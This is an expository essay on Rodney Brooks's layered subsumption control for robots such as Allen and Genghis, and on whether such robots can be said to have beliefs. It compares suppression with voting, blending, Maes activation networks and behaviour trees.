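# Attributing beliefs to robots without symbolic representations: layered control and the intentional stance

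## What beliefs, symbols and layered control are

Layered control builds a robot's control system as a stack of simpler ones. Each layer connects the sensors to the motors by itself and produces one kind of activity, such as avoiding obstacles. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a design of this kind in the mid-1980s and named it the subsumption architecture. His first robot to use it, Allen, was about 30 inches high, with three wheels and a ring of twelve sonar sensors. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes tests in a cluttered laboratory and a machine room. With its first three layers running, Allen usually picked out the most distant point in the room and headed for it. It detoured when people walked in front of it but still reached that point, even when it had to squeeze between closely spaced obstacles.

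Someone watching Allen would naturally say that it wanted to reach the far end of the room and believed the way was clear. It is hard to find anything inside the robot that corresponds to this belief. One small component checks the sonar readings for objects dead ahead and sends a halt signal if it finds any. If it finds none, it sends nothing, so the closest thing to "the way is clear" in this part of Allen is the absence of a signal. Another component sends an angle and a distance when it finds a free corridor, but it does so before the robot sets off, and those two numbers stay the same when a person steps into the path. What it could mean to say that Allen believes the way is clear, and whether that could be true, depends on what a belief is.

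### Belief and desire

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be the case. Most of the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) are mundane, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk, which a person can have without thinking about the mug. The object of a belief is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses, so a German and an English sentence with the same meaning express the same proposition. Propositions are true or false depending on how the world is, so a belief can be mistaken.

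One of the robot Allen's errors makes it tempting to say that it "thought there was a way through" a wall. When its sonars gave wrong readings, Allen sometimes selected a goal on the far side of a wall. It then drove up to the wall and usually stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the obstacle nearly cancelled out. It stayed there until a component that monitors idleness started a new scan of the room.

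Beliefs also guide action, but only in combination with other beliefs and desires. A person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep the water off and does not want to get wet. Someone who likes getting wet can also believe it will rain and leave the umbrella at home. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one, and her walk would not make sense without both the belief and the desire.

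Beliefs also combine to produce new ones. If Sydney hears that her brother drank the last bottle in the house, she can work out that the fridge holds no beer and stay on the sofa. This part of the ordinary notion of belief fits Allen worst. The silent halt wire runs only to the component that drives the robot forward, so its silence cannot be combined with a fact about where the corridor leads, or who usually walks there, to produce a conclusion that was not wired in.

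Beliefs and desires differ in whether the attitude or the world should change when the two don't match. This difference is usually called direction of fit, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses it to separate belief-like attitudes from desire-like ones. If the fridge turns out to be empty, Sydney's belief is wrong and she ought to drop it. Her desire for a beer is not at fault, and it gives her a reason to go to the shop and restock the fridge.

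On the theory of desire that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as the most widely held, a lack of feeling does not rule out desires in a machine. If Nora desires tea, on this theory, she is disposed to get herself some, and her pleasant thoughts about tea are a side effect. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, likewise describes an account on which desire is whatever works with belief to produce action, with no particular feeling required. Allen's persistence in getting to the far point at least looks like a candidate for desire in this sense.

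Philosophers disagree about what has to be inside a believer. Representationalists hold that believing something, in the central cases, means having a representation of it in one's head that is available for reasoning and for choosing what to do. Dispositionalists hold that belief depends on the pattern of actual and potential behaviour, and that inner structure matters only so far as it supports that pattern. The Stanford entry on belief illustrates this with an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a party activist. We know almost nothing about what goes on in his head, but it still seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points.

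Unlike Rudolfo, Allen shows only a small part of the behaviour a person would, and a dispositionalist can reasonably ask how much of the pattern belief requires. Allen is still a harder case than it looks, because a representationalist will look inside the robot for the right sort of token, while a dispositionalist will ask what else the robot would do.

### Stored sentences and the robot Shakey

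The kind of token that is easiest to recognise is a symbolic representation: an internal item with a meaning of its own, which a system can store, combine with others and use in inference. Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed between 1966 and 1972, ran on such tokens. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, work through a small example in which the robot has to fetch a box from the room next door. The stored sentences that matter are these:

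- INROOM(ROBOT, R1): the robot is in room R1.
- BOX(BOX1) and INROOM(BOX1, R2): there is a box, and it is in room R2.
- CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2): door D1 leads from room R1 to room R2.
- For all x, y and z, if CONNECTS(x, y, z), then CONNECTS(x, z, y): a door that leads one way also leads back.

The goal is another formula, which states that some box is in R1. Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, first tries to prove the goal from the stored sentences, but fails because the box is in R2. It then searches for an action whose listed effects would allow the proof to continue, and finds pushing a box through a door. This action requires the robot to be in the same room as the box, and a door to lead from that room to R1. These conditions become new goals, and STRIPS works backwards until it reaches an action the robot can take immediately. The resulting plan is to go through D1 into R2 and then push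 the box through D1 into R1.

The list does not contain the sentence that D1 leads from R2 to R1. STRIPS derives it from the sentence about D1 and the general rule about doors, and the pushing step depends on it. Here a theorem prover combines beliefs as in Sydney's case.

It works because the sentences have reusable parts. The token R2 appears in both the sentence about the box and the sentence about the door, and it stands for the same room in each. A device without this structure might go into one state when the box is in R2 and an unrelated state when the box and the robot are both in R2. Each state would track a fact, but neither would have parts that the device could reuse elsewhere.

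Shakey followed the sequence that Brooks, in *New Approaches to Robotics*, calls "sense-model-plan-act". A television camera took a picture, and a computer elsewhere in the building analysed it and added descriptions of the scene to a stored model of the world. STRIPS used the model to make a plan, which other programs translated into rolls, turns and pushes. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, describes the model as a single global data structure that the other routines could read and change. The model held statements about doors, wall faces, rooms, objects and the robot itself, for example that a certain door was open. It could also record incomplete information, for example that box 2 was in either room K2 or room K4.

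In a robot of this design, a belief would clearly be a formula in the model. Fikes and his colleagues write that the system "knows" of the doorway because the formula is in the model. Deleting the formula removes the knowledge, and adding a false one gives the robot, in the same sense, a false belief. The desire is the goal formula, which an operator typed in and the system kept separate from its description of the world. Even someone who denies that Shakey really believed anything could identify the formulas in question.

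Keeping such a model accurate takes work. When Shakey moved, the routine that moved it had to update the robot's recorded position, but other statements in the model might depend on the old position, such as one placing the robot next to a particular object. The planner used the whole model as its axioms, so an outdated statement could ruin a plan. SRI therefore made the action routines responsible for only a basic class of statements and attached to every other statement a list of the basic ones it depended on. When a program retrieved a dependent statement, the system checked its list and deleted the statement if any item on the list was no longer in the model.

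The robots also needed simplified surroundings. Brooks describes rooms that were bare apart from large painted blocks and wedges, with evenly coloured walls, careful lighting and dark baseboards that made the edge of the floor easy to find. In later robots that kept the same scheme, a single pass through the cycle could often take one to five minutes, or longer, so a person walking across the room would have left before the robot could include her in its plan.

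### Finite state machines and layers

Brooks built his layers out of much simpler parts called finite state machines. A finite state machine is always in exactly one of a fixed number of states and moves between them in response to inputs. The standard example is a coin-operated turnstile, which has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push by someone walking through locks it again. Pushing it while it is locked or adding a second coin while it is unlocked does nothing. The unlocked state carries some information, since the turnstile is normally in it only if somebody has paid. But the turnstile has no token for a person or a payment, so it has nothing it could recombine to represent "somebody has not paid".

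The modules in Allen are finite state machines with a few additions: they can time delays, store some data and calculate with it. The module that turns the robot is a fair specimen. It accepts a heading, commands the turn, hands the rest of the movement to another module and then goes into a waiting state in which it ignores all messages until the robot has stopped. Brooks found that sixteen states were more than enough for any module he had written. Modules communicate only by messages along fixed wires. They share no memory, and a new message simply overwrites an old one that the receiving module has not yet read. (In 1986 a single computer away from the robot was still simulating all of these little processors, so the simplicity belonged to the design and not yet to the hardware.)

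Brooks divided a robot's control system by activity. In older robots, sensing, modelling, planning and acting formed a chain, and engineers had to build some version of every link before the robot could run at all. The central model was slow to compute, depended on sensors that always have some error and often contradict each other, and described a world in which people kept moving about. In Brooks's robot Allen, the lowest layer keeps the robot from touching things, the next makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places. Brooks built and debugged the lowest layer first, as a complete working robot, and then left it unchanged. Later layers take over where necessary by replacing or blocking messages in the layers below. The lowest layer also handled moving people, a problem earlier projects had tended to put off, and two people together could herd the robot through a doorway.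 The 1986 paper offers modest evidence. The robot wandered for a few hours without a collision, but Brooks admits that the moving obstacles were kept slow.

Allen therefore raises two separate questions. The engineering question is what decides which command reaches the motors when the layer that heads for the far wall and the layer that avoids people send different ones. That depends on the wiring and the timing of the messages, and anyone with the diagrams can check it. The other question is whether Allen believes the way is clear. Two engineers could agree about every wire in the robot and still disagree about that, because one expects a belief to be a stored token and the other expects a pattern of behaviour. A visitor who has never seen the diagrams can still use belief talk to predict that Allen will go round her. She treats it as an agent with beliefs and desires, a strategy that the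 philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance.

The wiring completely explains why the robot got stuck at the wall. A sonar error put the goal in the wrong place, and the two forces nearly balanced. This explanation doesn't settle whether the robot was also wrong about something, in the way that Sydney is wrong about the fridge.

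## How higher layers override lower ones

When a person steps in front of Allen, the layer that steers it toward distant places and the layer that steers it away from objects send different movement commands. The newer layer's commands replace the older layer's at only a few points in Allen's wiring, and the result there depends on which wires meet and when the messages arrive. The layers are therefore not ranked as simply as the word "subsumption" suggests.

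### From the sonars to the wheels

The lowest layer, which *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* calls level 0, has six modules: Sonar, Collide, Feelforce, Runaway, Turn and Forward. Sonar filters out invalid readings from the twelve sensors and turns the rest into a map of each obstacle's direction and distance from the robot. Collide and Feelforce both use this map. Collide sends a halt signal to Forward. Feelforce treats each obstacle as a repelling force and sends the sum of these forces to Runaway. If the sum is large enough, Runaway sends Turn a command to rotate by some angle and then drive some distance.

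After the turn, Forward drives until the robot has covered the distance or a halt message arrives. When the wheels stop, Forward sends a reading from the shaft encoders, which measure how far the wheels have moved. This message also ends Turn's waiting state. With these six modules alone, Allen found a large empty space and stayed there until someone came near.

Level 1 adds two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander sends Avoid a new heading about every ten seconds. Avoid also receives the total force that Feelforce computes for Runaway. It combines the two and sends the result to Turn, where it replaces Runaway's command. The new layer therefore overrides the old one but also reads from it, since Avoid needs Feelforce's output to steer away from obstacles.

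Level 2 makes the robot explore. Its Status module monitors Turn and Forward, and reports whether the robot is busy. After each movement, it also reports how far the robot has turned and rolled. Whenlook reads the busy signal, and once the robot has been idle for a few seconds, it starts a search for a corridor of free space and blocks Wander's headings so that the robot doesn't wander off during the search. A module called Look runs the search and discards poor candidates. Brooks planned to use a pair of cameras to find the corridors, but the vision module was unfinished, so the robot used a sonar-based substitute.

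Pathplan receives the angle and distance of an acceptable corridor. It then sends Avoid headings that replace the ones from Wander. Meanwhile, Integrate adds up the movements that Status reports and sends the running total to Pathplan, which stops when the total is close enough to the goal. Because the total is based on wheel movement, the robot can end up short of the goal if a wheel slips, even though Pathplan's figures show that it has arrived.

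In this wiring Pathplan never sends a command to the wheels. Its headings, like Wander's, have to go through Avoid.

### Suppression and inhibition

Brooks lets one module interfere with another in two ways, each using an extra wire. In suppression, the wire ends at a module's input. A message on it enters the module as if it had come along the usual wire, and blocks messages from the usual source for a preset time. In inhibition, the wire ends at a module's output. A message on it blocks the module's messages on that line for a preset time, without replacing them.

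Avoid suppresses Turn's input, so Turn receives Avoid's command and, for a while, none of Runaway's. Whenlook inhibits Wander's output, so Avoid receives no random heading. Blocked messages are lost rather than queued, and the module that sent them gets no signal of this, so Runaway goes on computing commands exactly as it did before Brooks added level 1.

Brooks counts this as a source of robustness. A layer can suppress a lower one only by supplying replacement messages, so if it fails to produce any in time, the lower layer's messages get through and the robot still does something sensible. Flynn and Brooks (1987), in *MIT Mobile Robots*, make the same claim for higher layers that fail or stay inactive. The claim is sound for a layer that stops sending messages, but it doesn't cover a fault that makes Avoid repeatedly send bad headings, because each bad heading would also block Runaway's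 commands.

Inhibition is riskier still, because it can leave the robot with no command. A September 1985 memo, an earlier version of *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, describes a level 2 module called Grabber. Before a new planned movement, Grabber halted the motors so that the sensors would give steady readings, then inhibited several lower modules, including Runaway, for two seconds. Brooks noted that the robot could not avoid objects that approached it during that time.

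The wiring he published in 1986 handles the same problem with less interference in the lower layers. Whenlook blocks Wander but leaves Runaway connected, so if somebody walks up to Allen during the search for a corridor, Runaway can still move the robot away. Whenlook also resets Integrate at the start of the search, so Integrate's total includes this movement and Pathplan can allow for it. The higher layer therefore no longer needs to prevent the lower one from moving the robot.

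### How long an override lasts

In the early design, a single message took over a wire for a fixed period that the designer had to choose in advance. The 1985 memo includes the full code with these periods. Avoid took over the motor module's input for 1.5 seconds (one motor module did the work of Turn and Forward at the time), and Pathplan took over Avoid's heading input for 15 seconds. Each period was long enough to block at least one message from the competing module. Runaway could send a command every second, because Sonar sent a map every second, and Wander sent a heading every ten seconds.

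The 1986 paper sets Avoid's hold on Turn at 20.0 and gives no unit. If the unit is still the second, Runaway would hardly ever get through while level 1 was active, because Wander's headings would make Avoid renew its hold about every ten seconds, before it expired. Yet Brooks reports that under level 1 control Allen tended to overshoot to places where Runaway reacted. Perhaps the unit had changed, or the robot used a different value from the printed one.

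A long hold also keeps the lower layer blocked after the reason for the override has disappeared. By the end of the decade the group had adopted a different rule, which Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, credits to work by his colleague Jonathan Connell. In most of the robots, each module's clock ticked about every 0.04 seconds. A module could send at most one message per tick along a wire, and a suppressing or inhibiting message held the wire for two ticks, so the overriding module had to keep sending messages to stay in control.

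The table below applies the later rule to Allen's old modules, using a made-up sequence. At every tick, Runaway sends a command to back away. At ticks 2, 5 and 6, Avoid also sends a command to bear right. The last column shows which message arrives at Turn's input, leaving aside whether Turn is free to act on it.

| Tick | Time | Runaway sends | Avoid sends | Arrives at Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
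| 1 | 0.00 s | back away | nothing | back away |
| 2 | 0.04 s | back away | bear right | bear right |
| 3 | 0.08 s | back away | nothing | nothing |
| 4 | 0.12 s | back away | nothing | back away |
| 5 | 0.16 s | back away | bear right | bear right |
| 6 | 0.20 s | back away | bear right | bear right |
| 7 | 0.24 s | back away | nothing | nothing |
| 8 | 0.28 s | back away | nothing | back away |

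At tick 3 Turn receives nothing, although Runaway has sent a command, because Avoid's message from tick 2 still holds the wire. One tick later the hold has expired and Runaway is back in control. At tick 6 Avoid sends again before its hold from tick 5 runs out, which extends the hold to the end of tick 7. (Real messages would not line up this neatly, because the modules' clocks are not in step with each other.)

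With the 1.5-second override in the 1985 code, Avoid's single message at tick 2 would have kept Runaway's messages off the wire until about thirty ticks after the end of the table. Under the later rule, a layer that breaks down or no longer needs to intervene loses control of the wire in less than a tenth of a second. The designer no longer has to guess how long an override should last, but has to build modules that keep sending their messages for as long as the override is needed.

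### Why the higher layer does not simply win

In Allen, Avoid combines the outputs of the two layers before it sends a command, although the table makes arbitration look like a choice between two complete commands. Avoid treats the desired heading as a force that pulls the robot, adds the repelling forces from the obstacles, and steers in the direction of the sum. In the 1986 version, an obstacle's force is inversely proportional to the square of its distance.

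Here is an illustrative case with made-up numbers. One obstacle stands 0.5 metres ahead of the robot and another 1 metre to its left. With forces scaled so that an obstacle at 1 metre repels with a force of 1:

- The obstacle ahead pushes the robot backwards with a force of 1/0.5² = 4.
- The obstacle on the left pushes it to the right with a force of 1/1² = 1.
- The desired heading pulls it forwards with a force of 5.

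The forward force of 5 and the backward force of 4 leave 1 forward, and another force of 1 points right. The sum therefore points 45 degrees to the right of straight ahead, with a strength of about 1.4. If Pathplan supplied the heading, that heading was straight ahead. Runaway, which uses only the obstacle forces, would have sent the robot almost straight back, so the command that Turn receives matches neither.

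Whether the robot goes round an obstacle or retreats from it depends here on an exponent inside one module of level 0, since the wires and the order of the layers are the same in both cases. In the 1985 version the force fell with the fifth power of the distance, because Brooks wanted distant obstacles to matter little and very close ones to matter a great deal. The obstacle ahead would then push back with a force of 1/0.5⁵ = 32, and the same heading would produce a sum that points almost directly backwards. When the forces nearly cancel, Avoid sends no command, as happened when Allen stalled at the wall.

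The halt signal also limits the higher layers. Avoid's command replaces Runaway's at the input to Turn, but the halt signal travels from Collide to Forward on a separate wire. If a person steps into the path after Turn has accepted a command from the exploring layer, Collide can still stop the wheels. Brooks describes this reflex as running unchanged beneath the later layers. His group used the same arrangement in Tom and Jerry, two toy cars with infrared sensors, whose top layer chased moving objects. The bottom layer stopped the cars before they hit their targets, so they followed at a short distance, although no module was designed to maintain it.

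The halt reflex keeps this power only if the designer lets no other module block its signal. The architecture itself gives no special protection to this most basic safety reflex. In the 1985 memo, the robot finished a planned movement by turning on the spot to a final orientation. An obstacle passing in front of the sonars during the turn could have triggered Collide unnecessarily, so the level 2 module that controlled the turn inhibited the halt signal for 2.5 seconds.

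A higher layer can also fail to override a lower one because its command arrives too late. While Allen is moving, Turn ignores every new command, whichever layer sends it. Suppose Runaway has just made the robot back away from somebody, and Pathplan's next heading reaches Avoid a moment later. Turn ignores the resulting command from Avoid, and the robot continues the movement that Runaway started. Only the halt signal can cut that movement short.

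Messages are also lost when newer ones overwrite them, and Brooks says that lost messages were quite common. Modules don't acknowledge the messages they receive, so the sender gets no signal showing whether a message led to a movement or was lost before being read.

Pathplan copes with all this because it doesn't need the robot to follow every heading. In the 1985 code, it sends a heading and then waits for a new total from Integrate. If the robot is close enough to the goal, Pathplan stops. If not, it calculates a new heading from the robot's current position. This procedure is the same whether the robot followed the last heading, swerved round a chair or moved because of Runaway. The exploring layer therefore directs the robot over a series of movements, although it may not control any particular one.

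Even where suppression applies, the higher level does not always take priority. Several suppressing wires can end at the same input, and Brooks then joins them with a logical OR, so a message on any of them gets through. In the 1985 wiring, Avoid from level 1 and the level 2 module for final turns each suppressed the motor module's input for 1.5 seconds, and neither had priority over the other. Timing kept their commands from conflicting. The final turn began only after Pathplan had finished sending headings, and those headings kept Wander's from reaching Avoid for some seconds longer.

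### Genghis and rough ground

Most conflicts between Allen's layers are over which direction the robot should go. Genghis, the six-legged walking robot described in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989), has twelve motors to control. Each leg has one motor that swings it back and forth and another that lifts and lowers it. The complete control system contains 57 finite state machines, most of them copies that each serve one leg.

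A walking step results from several small overrides. One module pushes a leg down whenever it is up. To take a step, another module suppresses this downward command and lifts the leg. A raised leg triggers a module that swings it forward and suppresses the messages it receives from a central balancing module, which adjusts the legs to bring the sum of all six forward and backward angles to zero. The other legs still receive these messages and swing back slightly to compensate. Because they are on the ground, they push the body forwards. A single module sets the order in which the legs lift. It can lift three legs at once every 1.2 seconds, or one leg every 0.4 seconds, and a full cycle takes 2.4 seconds either way.

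With only this much control, Genghis walks but pitches and rolls a good deal when it meets an obstacle. Brooks therefore added a layer that makes the legs give way when rough ground resists them. If the force on a leg's lifting motor rises above a threshold as the leg comes down, the new modules raise the leg a little, so landing on a block no longer tips the whole body.

This correction fails when the robot is already steeply tilted. The legs at the lower end carry most of the weight, and the compliance modules respond to the high force by lifting them. That end then sags further, which increases the load and worsens the tilt. To prevent this, Brooks added two modules that read the inclinometer, a tilt sensor. One module handles forward pitch and the other backward pitch. When the pitch is high, they inhibit the output of the compliance modules for the affected legs. Otherwise, compliance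 works as before.

The inclinometer modules only stop the compliance layer's correction in the one situation where it does harm; they send no position to any leg. Simply ranking them above the compliance layer would miss this, because they have no command to substitute and need to output nothing most of the time.

Brooks measured the effect on a flat surface with a single obstacle 5 centimetres high. He took the standard deviation of the tilt readings over 12 seconds, so a lower number means a steadier body:

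| Control system | Pitch | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Simple walking | 3.592 | 0.624 |
| With compliance added | 2.325 | 0.451 |
| With inclinometer modules added | 1.921 | 0.458 |

Compliance reduced the variation in pitch by about a third, and the inclinometer modules reduced the remainder by roughly a sixth. Roll stayed about the same when the inclinometer modules were added, as one would expect, since they react only to pitch. These results support the idea that an added layer can repair a fault in an older one without changing it. However, they come from short runs over one small obstacle, and the inclinometers distinguished only sixteen levels of tilt over a range of about 35 degrees, so the third decimal place means little.

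Genghis also has a kind of connection that Brooks calls defaulting. It works like suppression, except that the original wire overrides the added one whenever the two compete. The compliance modules use it. They can hold a leg where it is, but a command from the older stepping module to lift the leg overrides their message. Other additions change the legs' behaviour without blocking anything. For instance, when a whisker touches an obstacle, a module raises the height to which the front leg on that side will lift on its next step, and the older modules carry out the step as usual.

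### What Brooks's group tested

In August 1985 Allen's hardware and communication links were not yet ready for the layered control system, and the memo reports only simulated runs. To make the simulation more demanding, Brooks made the robot's turns and movements differ from the commanded ones by up to 5 percent and let its sonar beams bounce off several walls before returning with added noise. Levels 0 and 1 made the simulated robot wander without hitting anything. With the finished parts of level 2 added, it headed for two goals in turn, reached both approximately, and went back to wandering.

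In the 1986 paper's simulations, the vision system was unfinished, so a substitute module supplied two exact corridor descriptions. The robot still avoided a square obstacle on the way, as it should if Pathplan's headings suppress Wander's and leave the obstacle forces alone. Brooks reports that the physical robot ran for a few hours among slow-moving obstacles without a collision, but he doesn't give the number of runs or any measure of how cluttered the rooms were. He expects that a fast enough object or a crowded enough room could cause a collision.

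By November 1987 Flynn and Brooks reported that three layers worked on the physical Allen, although an external computer still ran them over a cable. The group had also found it easy to swap in other behaviours, such as finding doors. It then stopped adding layers to Allen and turned to the toy cars Tom and Jerry and a can-collecting robot, Herbert, to show how little computing power the design needed. All three layers of the toy cars fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates.

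These trials are good evidence that suppression can combine a few simple activities in real time and in ordinary rooms, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in larger systems. In 1990 Brooks still listed as unsolved the problem of making more than about a dozen behaviour-producing modules work together productively. His papers on Allen and Genghis also report no run in which the same robot settled the same conflicts by a different method, so the trials don't show whether suppression worked better than an alternative would have.

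## Fixed priority compared with voting and blending

Suppression is one way to decide which of several conflicting commands reaches the wheels. Any such procedure is called arbitration, and it usually takes one of three forms.

- Fixed priority: the designer ranks the sources of commands in advance, and the robot carries out the command of the highest-ranked source that is sending one.
- Voting: each source scores every command on a list of candidates, and an arbiter adds the scores and picks the candidate with the highest total.
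- Blending: each source sends one command, usually with a strength attached, and the robot carries out the sum or the weighted average.

The program with the highest priority need not be the most sophisticated. *Sensor-based Distributed Control Scheme for Mobile Robots*, by Dekhil, Sobh and Efros, describes a scheme in which several programs send commands to a server and collision avoidance always ranks first.

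### Three headings

Suppose a robot can turn 60 degrees left, go straight ahead or turn 60 degrees right. Its goal layer scores left highest, because the goal lies that way. A cabinet blocks every heading from 10 to 90 degrees to the left, so the obstacle layer vetoes left. It scores right slightly above straight ahead, which would also be safe. The numbers here are made up:

| Heading | Goal layer | Obstacle layer | Total |
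|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +5 | veto | ruled out |
| Straight ahead | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| Right | −4 | +3 | −1 |

Under fixed priority, each layer sends only its top-scoring heading. The robot turns into the cabinet if the goal layer ranks higher, and turns right, away from the goal, if the obstacle layer does. Straight ahead can't win under either ranking because neither layer sends it, but it wins under voting with a total of 5.

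Blending does badly here because it steers the robot towards the cabinet. If each layer's preferred heading is weighted by its score, the average is (5 × 60 − 3 × 60)/8 = 15 degrees to the left, which points at the cabinet. The veto has no effect because the obstacle layer's command contains only "right". Equal weights would send the robot straight ahead, which is safe only because of where the cabinet happens to be. If the cabinet were directly in front of the robot, and one layer steered left around it while the other steered right, the equal average would drive the robot into it.

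The priority case illustrates an objection to subsumption that Rosenblatt and Payton raised in *A fine-grained alternative to the subsumption architecture for mobile robot control* (1989). They considered subsumption a powerful way to combine simple behaviours, but found that it had basic limitations because the information inside a behaviour was inaccessible. In the example, the obstacle layer has already determined that straight ahead is safe. That result is lost when the layer sends only "right", and a higher layer that overrides "right" discards that output too.

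Kaminka points out in the lecture notes *Command and Behavior Fusion* that a goal layer that overrides obstacle avoidance still has to avoid obstacles, so it may need to contain the lower layer's decision-making as well as its own. Allen's Avoid module partly avoids this duplication by reading the obstacle forces that the lowest layer has already computed. But such connections can cause problems. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* quotes Hartley and Pipitone, who experimented with subsumption and complained that upper layers interfered with the insides of lower ones, so that a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, could mean redesigning the whole controller. They also found that the low level should sometimes override the high one.

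### What voting keeps, and what the weights decide

In Kaminka's account, Rosenblatt and Payton's remedy is to have every behaviour give a weight to every possible command, and to let any behaviour read the weights inside another. A behaviour that sets the robot's speed can then use the list of safe turns as well as the chosen turn. Payton, Rosenblatt and Keirsey (1990), in *Plan guided reaction*, applied the same principle to the connection between a planner and the behaviours below it, after trouble with abstraction in a hierarchical system for driving across open country.

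*DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997), short for Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, describes a later system in which behaviours vote for actions and a central arbiter chooses one without averaging the commands. Rosenblatt's thesis of the same year, also titled *DAMN*, reports that the system combined modules for road following, cross-country driving and obstacle avoidance on several robots.

Voting makes the outcome depend on how much each behaviour's scores count. Kaminka gives an example with four headings, in degrees, where positive numbers turn away from an obstacle on the left. The last two columns double the weight of one behaviour and halve the other's:

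| Heading | Avoid | Seek goal | Equal weights | Obstacle close | Obstacle not close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −20 | +25 | +5 | −27.5 | +40 |
| 20 | −10 | +5 | −5 | −17.5 | +5 |
| 30 | +30 | +10 | +40 | +65 | +35 |
| 160 | +60 | −30 | +30 | +105 | −30 |

With equal weights, the robot heads 30 degrees away from the obstacle. With weights that depend on distance, it turns almost all the way around when the obstacle is close and heads 20 degrees towards the obstacle's side when it isn't. The two columns of raw scores give no reason to prefer any of these headings. The designer has to choose the weights, much as Brooks had to choose the order of the layers, though weights can change with the situation.

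Voting on speed and heading separately can also produce a bad command. If one behaviour wins on speed and another on heading, the robot may take a sharp turn at a speed that is safe only in a straight line. To prevent this, Kaminka has behaviours vote on combinations of speed and heading.

A veto can fail even when every heading has a score. Pfluger (1993), in *A fuzzy logic approach to command arbitration for an autonomous mobile robot*, extended the Payton–Rosenblatt method with fuzzy logic, in which a heading can be acceptable to any degree between 0 and 1. A fuzzy controller must reduce these degrees to one command, commonly by taking the centre of the acceptable region. That centre can be a forbidden heading if there are acceptable headings on both sides of it. Pfluger found that existing methods were limited in handling prohibitions and developed a new one. The cabinet problem can therefore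 return at the last step, after the layers have passed on everything they computed.

The lost information may not always matter. In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson tested an architecture that attends selectively to its surroundings against an extended version of Rosenblatt and Payton's design, which had done best in earlier tests in the same simulated world. Bryson concludes that an agent can ignore otherwise significant parts of a complex and hostile environment while it pursues something more important, and still be very successful. This weakens the general case for keeping every score, but it doesn't help the robot facing the cabinet, because that robot ignores the thing it is about to hit.

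### Adding forces

Ronald Arkin's motor schemas are the best-known form of blending. A motor schema is a small program for one kind of movement, such as staying on a path, paired with a perceptual schema that extracts only the sensor data the movement needs. In *Motor Schema — Based Mobile Robot Navigation* (Arkin, 1989), the robot starts a separate copy of the avoidance schema for each obstacle it detects. Every active schema produces a velocity vector, and the robot follows the sum of these vectors.

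An obstacle of radius R repels the robot within a distance S of the obstacle's centre. The repulsion grows linearly as the robot approaches. When the robot is at a distance d from the centre, between R and S, the strength is G(S − d)/(S − R), where G is a gain that the designer sets. The repulsion is zero beyond S and infinite inside the obstacle. For a post with R = 0.5 metres, S = 2.5 metres and G = 1, the repulsion at 1.5 metres from the centre is (2.5 − 1.5)/(2.5 − 0.5) = 0.5.

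This makes blending less dangerous than the cabinet example suggests. If the summed force points at an obstacle, it changes as the robot approaches, because the repulsion keeps growing. Blending typically fails when the forces balance and the robot gets stuck, as Allen did at the wall. This can happen when something blocks the whole pavement. In Arkin's fix, the path schema, which keeps the robot on the pavement, weakens its force until the robot has gone round the obstacle. In a corridor that would send the robot into a wall, so there the path schema keeps its full strength, and the robot stops and requests another route from a planner. Another fix adds a small random force to move the robot out of places where the other forces balance.

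Arkin tested the schemas on a robot called HARV, which could follow corridors, wind through obstacles outdoors and be herded by people. In front of a closed door, it rocked back and forth until somebody opened the door, then drove on. Entering a doorway smoothly was harder and took careful tuning of the gains and the angle of approach, because HARV needed two or three seconds to process a sonar scan and so steered by old data while it was moving.

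### Priorities that change with the situation

A strict ranking of modules can change over time. In *How to Do the Right Thing*, Pattie Maes (1989) gives every module a list of conditions that must hold before it can run, lists of the conditions it would make true or false, and a number called its activation. The current situation adds activation to modules whose conditions already hold, and goals add it to modules that would achieve them. A module that can't run yet passes activation to modules that would make its missing conditions true, and one that can run passes it to modules it would enable. Modules also reduce the activation of others that would undo their conditions. The most active module whose conditions all hold takes control, provided its activation exceeds a threshold. If no module qualifies, the network lowers the threshold and repeats the process.

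Shakey's errand with the box shows the effect. The goal sends activation to the module for pushing the box through the door, but that module can't run because the robot is in the wrong room. It passes activation back to the module for going through the door, which can run. Once the robot is in the other room, the pushing module can run too. The robot performs the two actions in the order STRIPS would have planned, although no plan is written down anywhere in the network. The network still selects only one module at a time, so Rosenblatt and Payton's objection still applies.

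In three-layer systems, a separate program selects which behaviours compete. Gat divides the work according to what the programs store. The controller runs fast feedback loops with little or no memory, the sequencer switches these loops on and off using a record of what has happened, and the deliberator does slow work such as planning, which involves predicting the future. Gat's robot Alfred, which competed in a 1993 robot contest, used only the controller to turn away from an obstacle on one side. When an obstacle was straight ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing a side, so another routine swung the robot from side to side through wider and wider angles until it could move forward.

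Behaviour trees organise this kind of switching in a single structure. At regular intervals, a signal passes from the root of the tree to its branches, and each branch it reaches reports "success", "failure" or "running". A fallback node tries its branches in order and stops at the first that reports success or running. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *How Behavior Trees Modularize Hybrid Control Systems*, use this node to reproduce subsumption. They put the controllers under one fallback node, highest priority first, and have each report "running" when it needs to act and "failure" when it doesn't. The first controller that needs to act controls the motors, and the tree doesn't reach the ones after it.

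Behaviour trees generalise subsumption in the sense that they can also express sequences and other arrangements. The construction treats subsumption as a ranking of whole controllers. Allen's actual wiring is more complicated, with timed overrides and a halt signal that bypasses the mechanism that chooses between steering commands.

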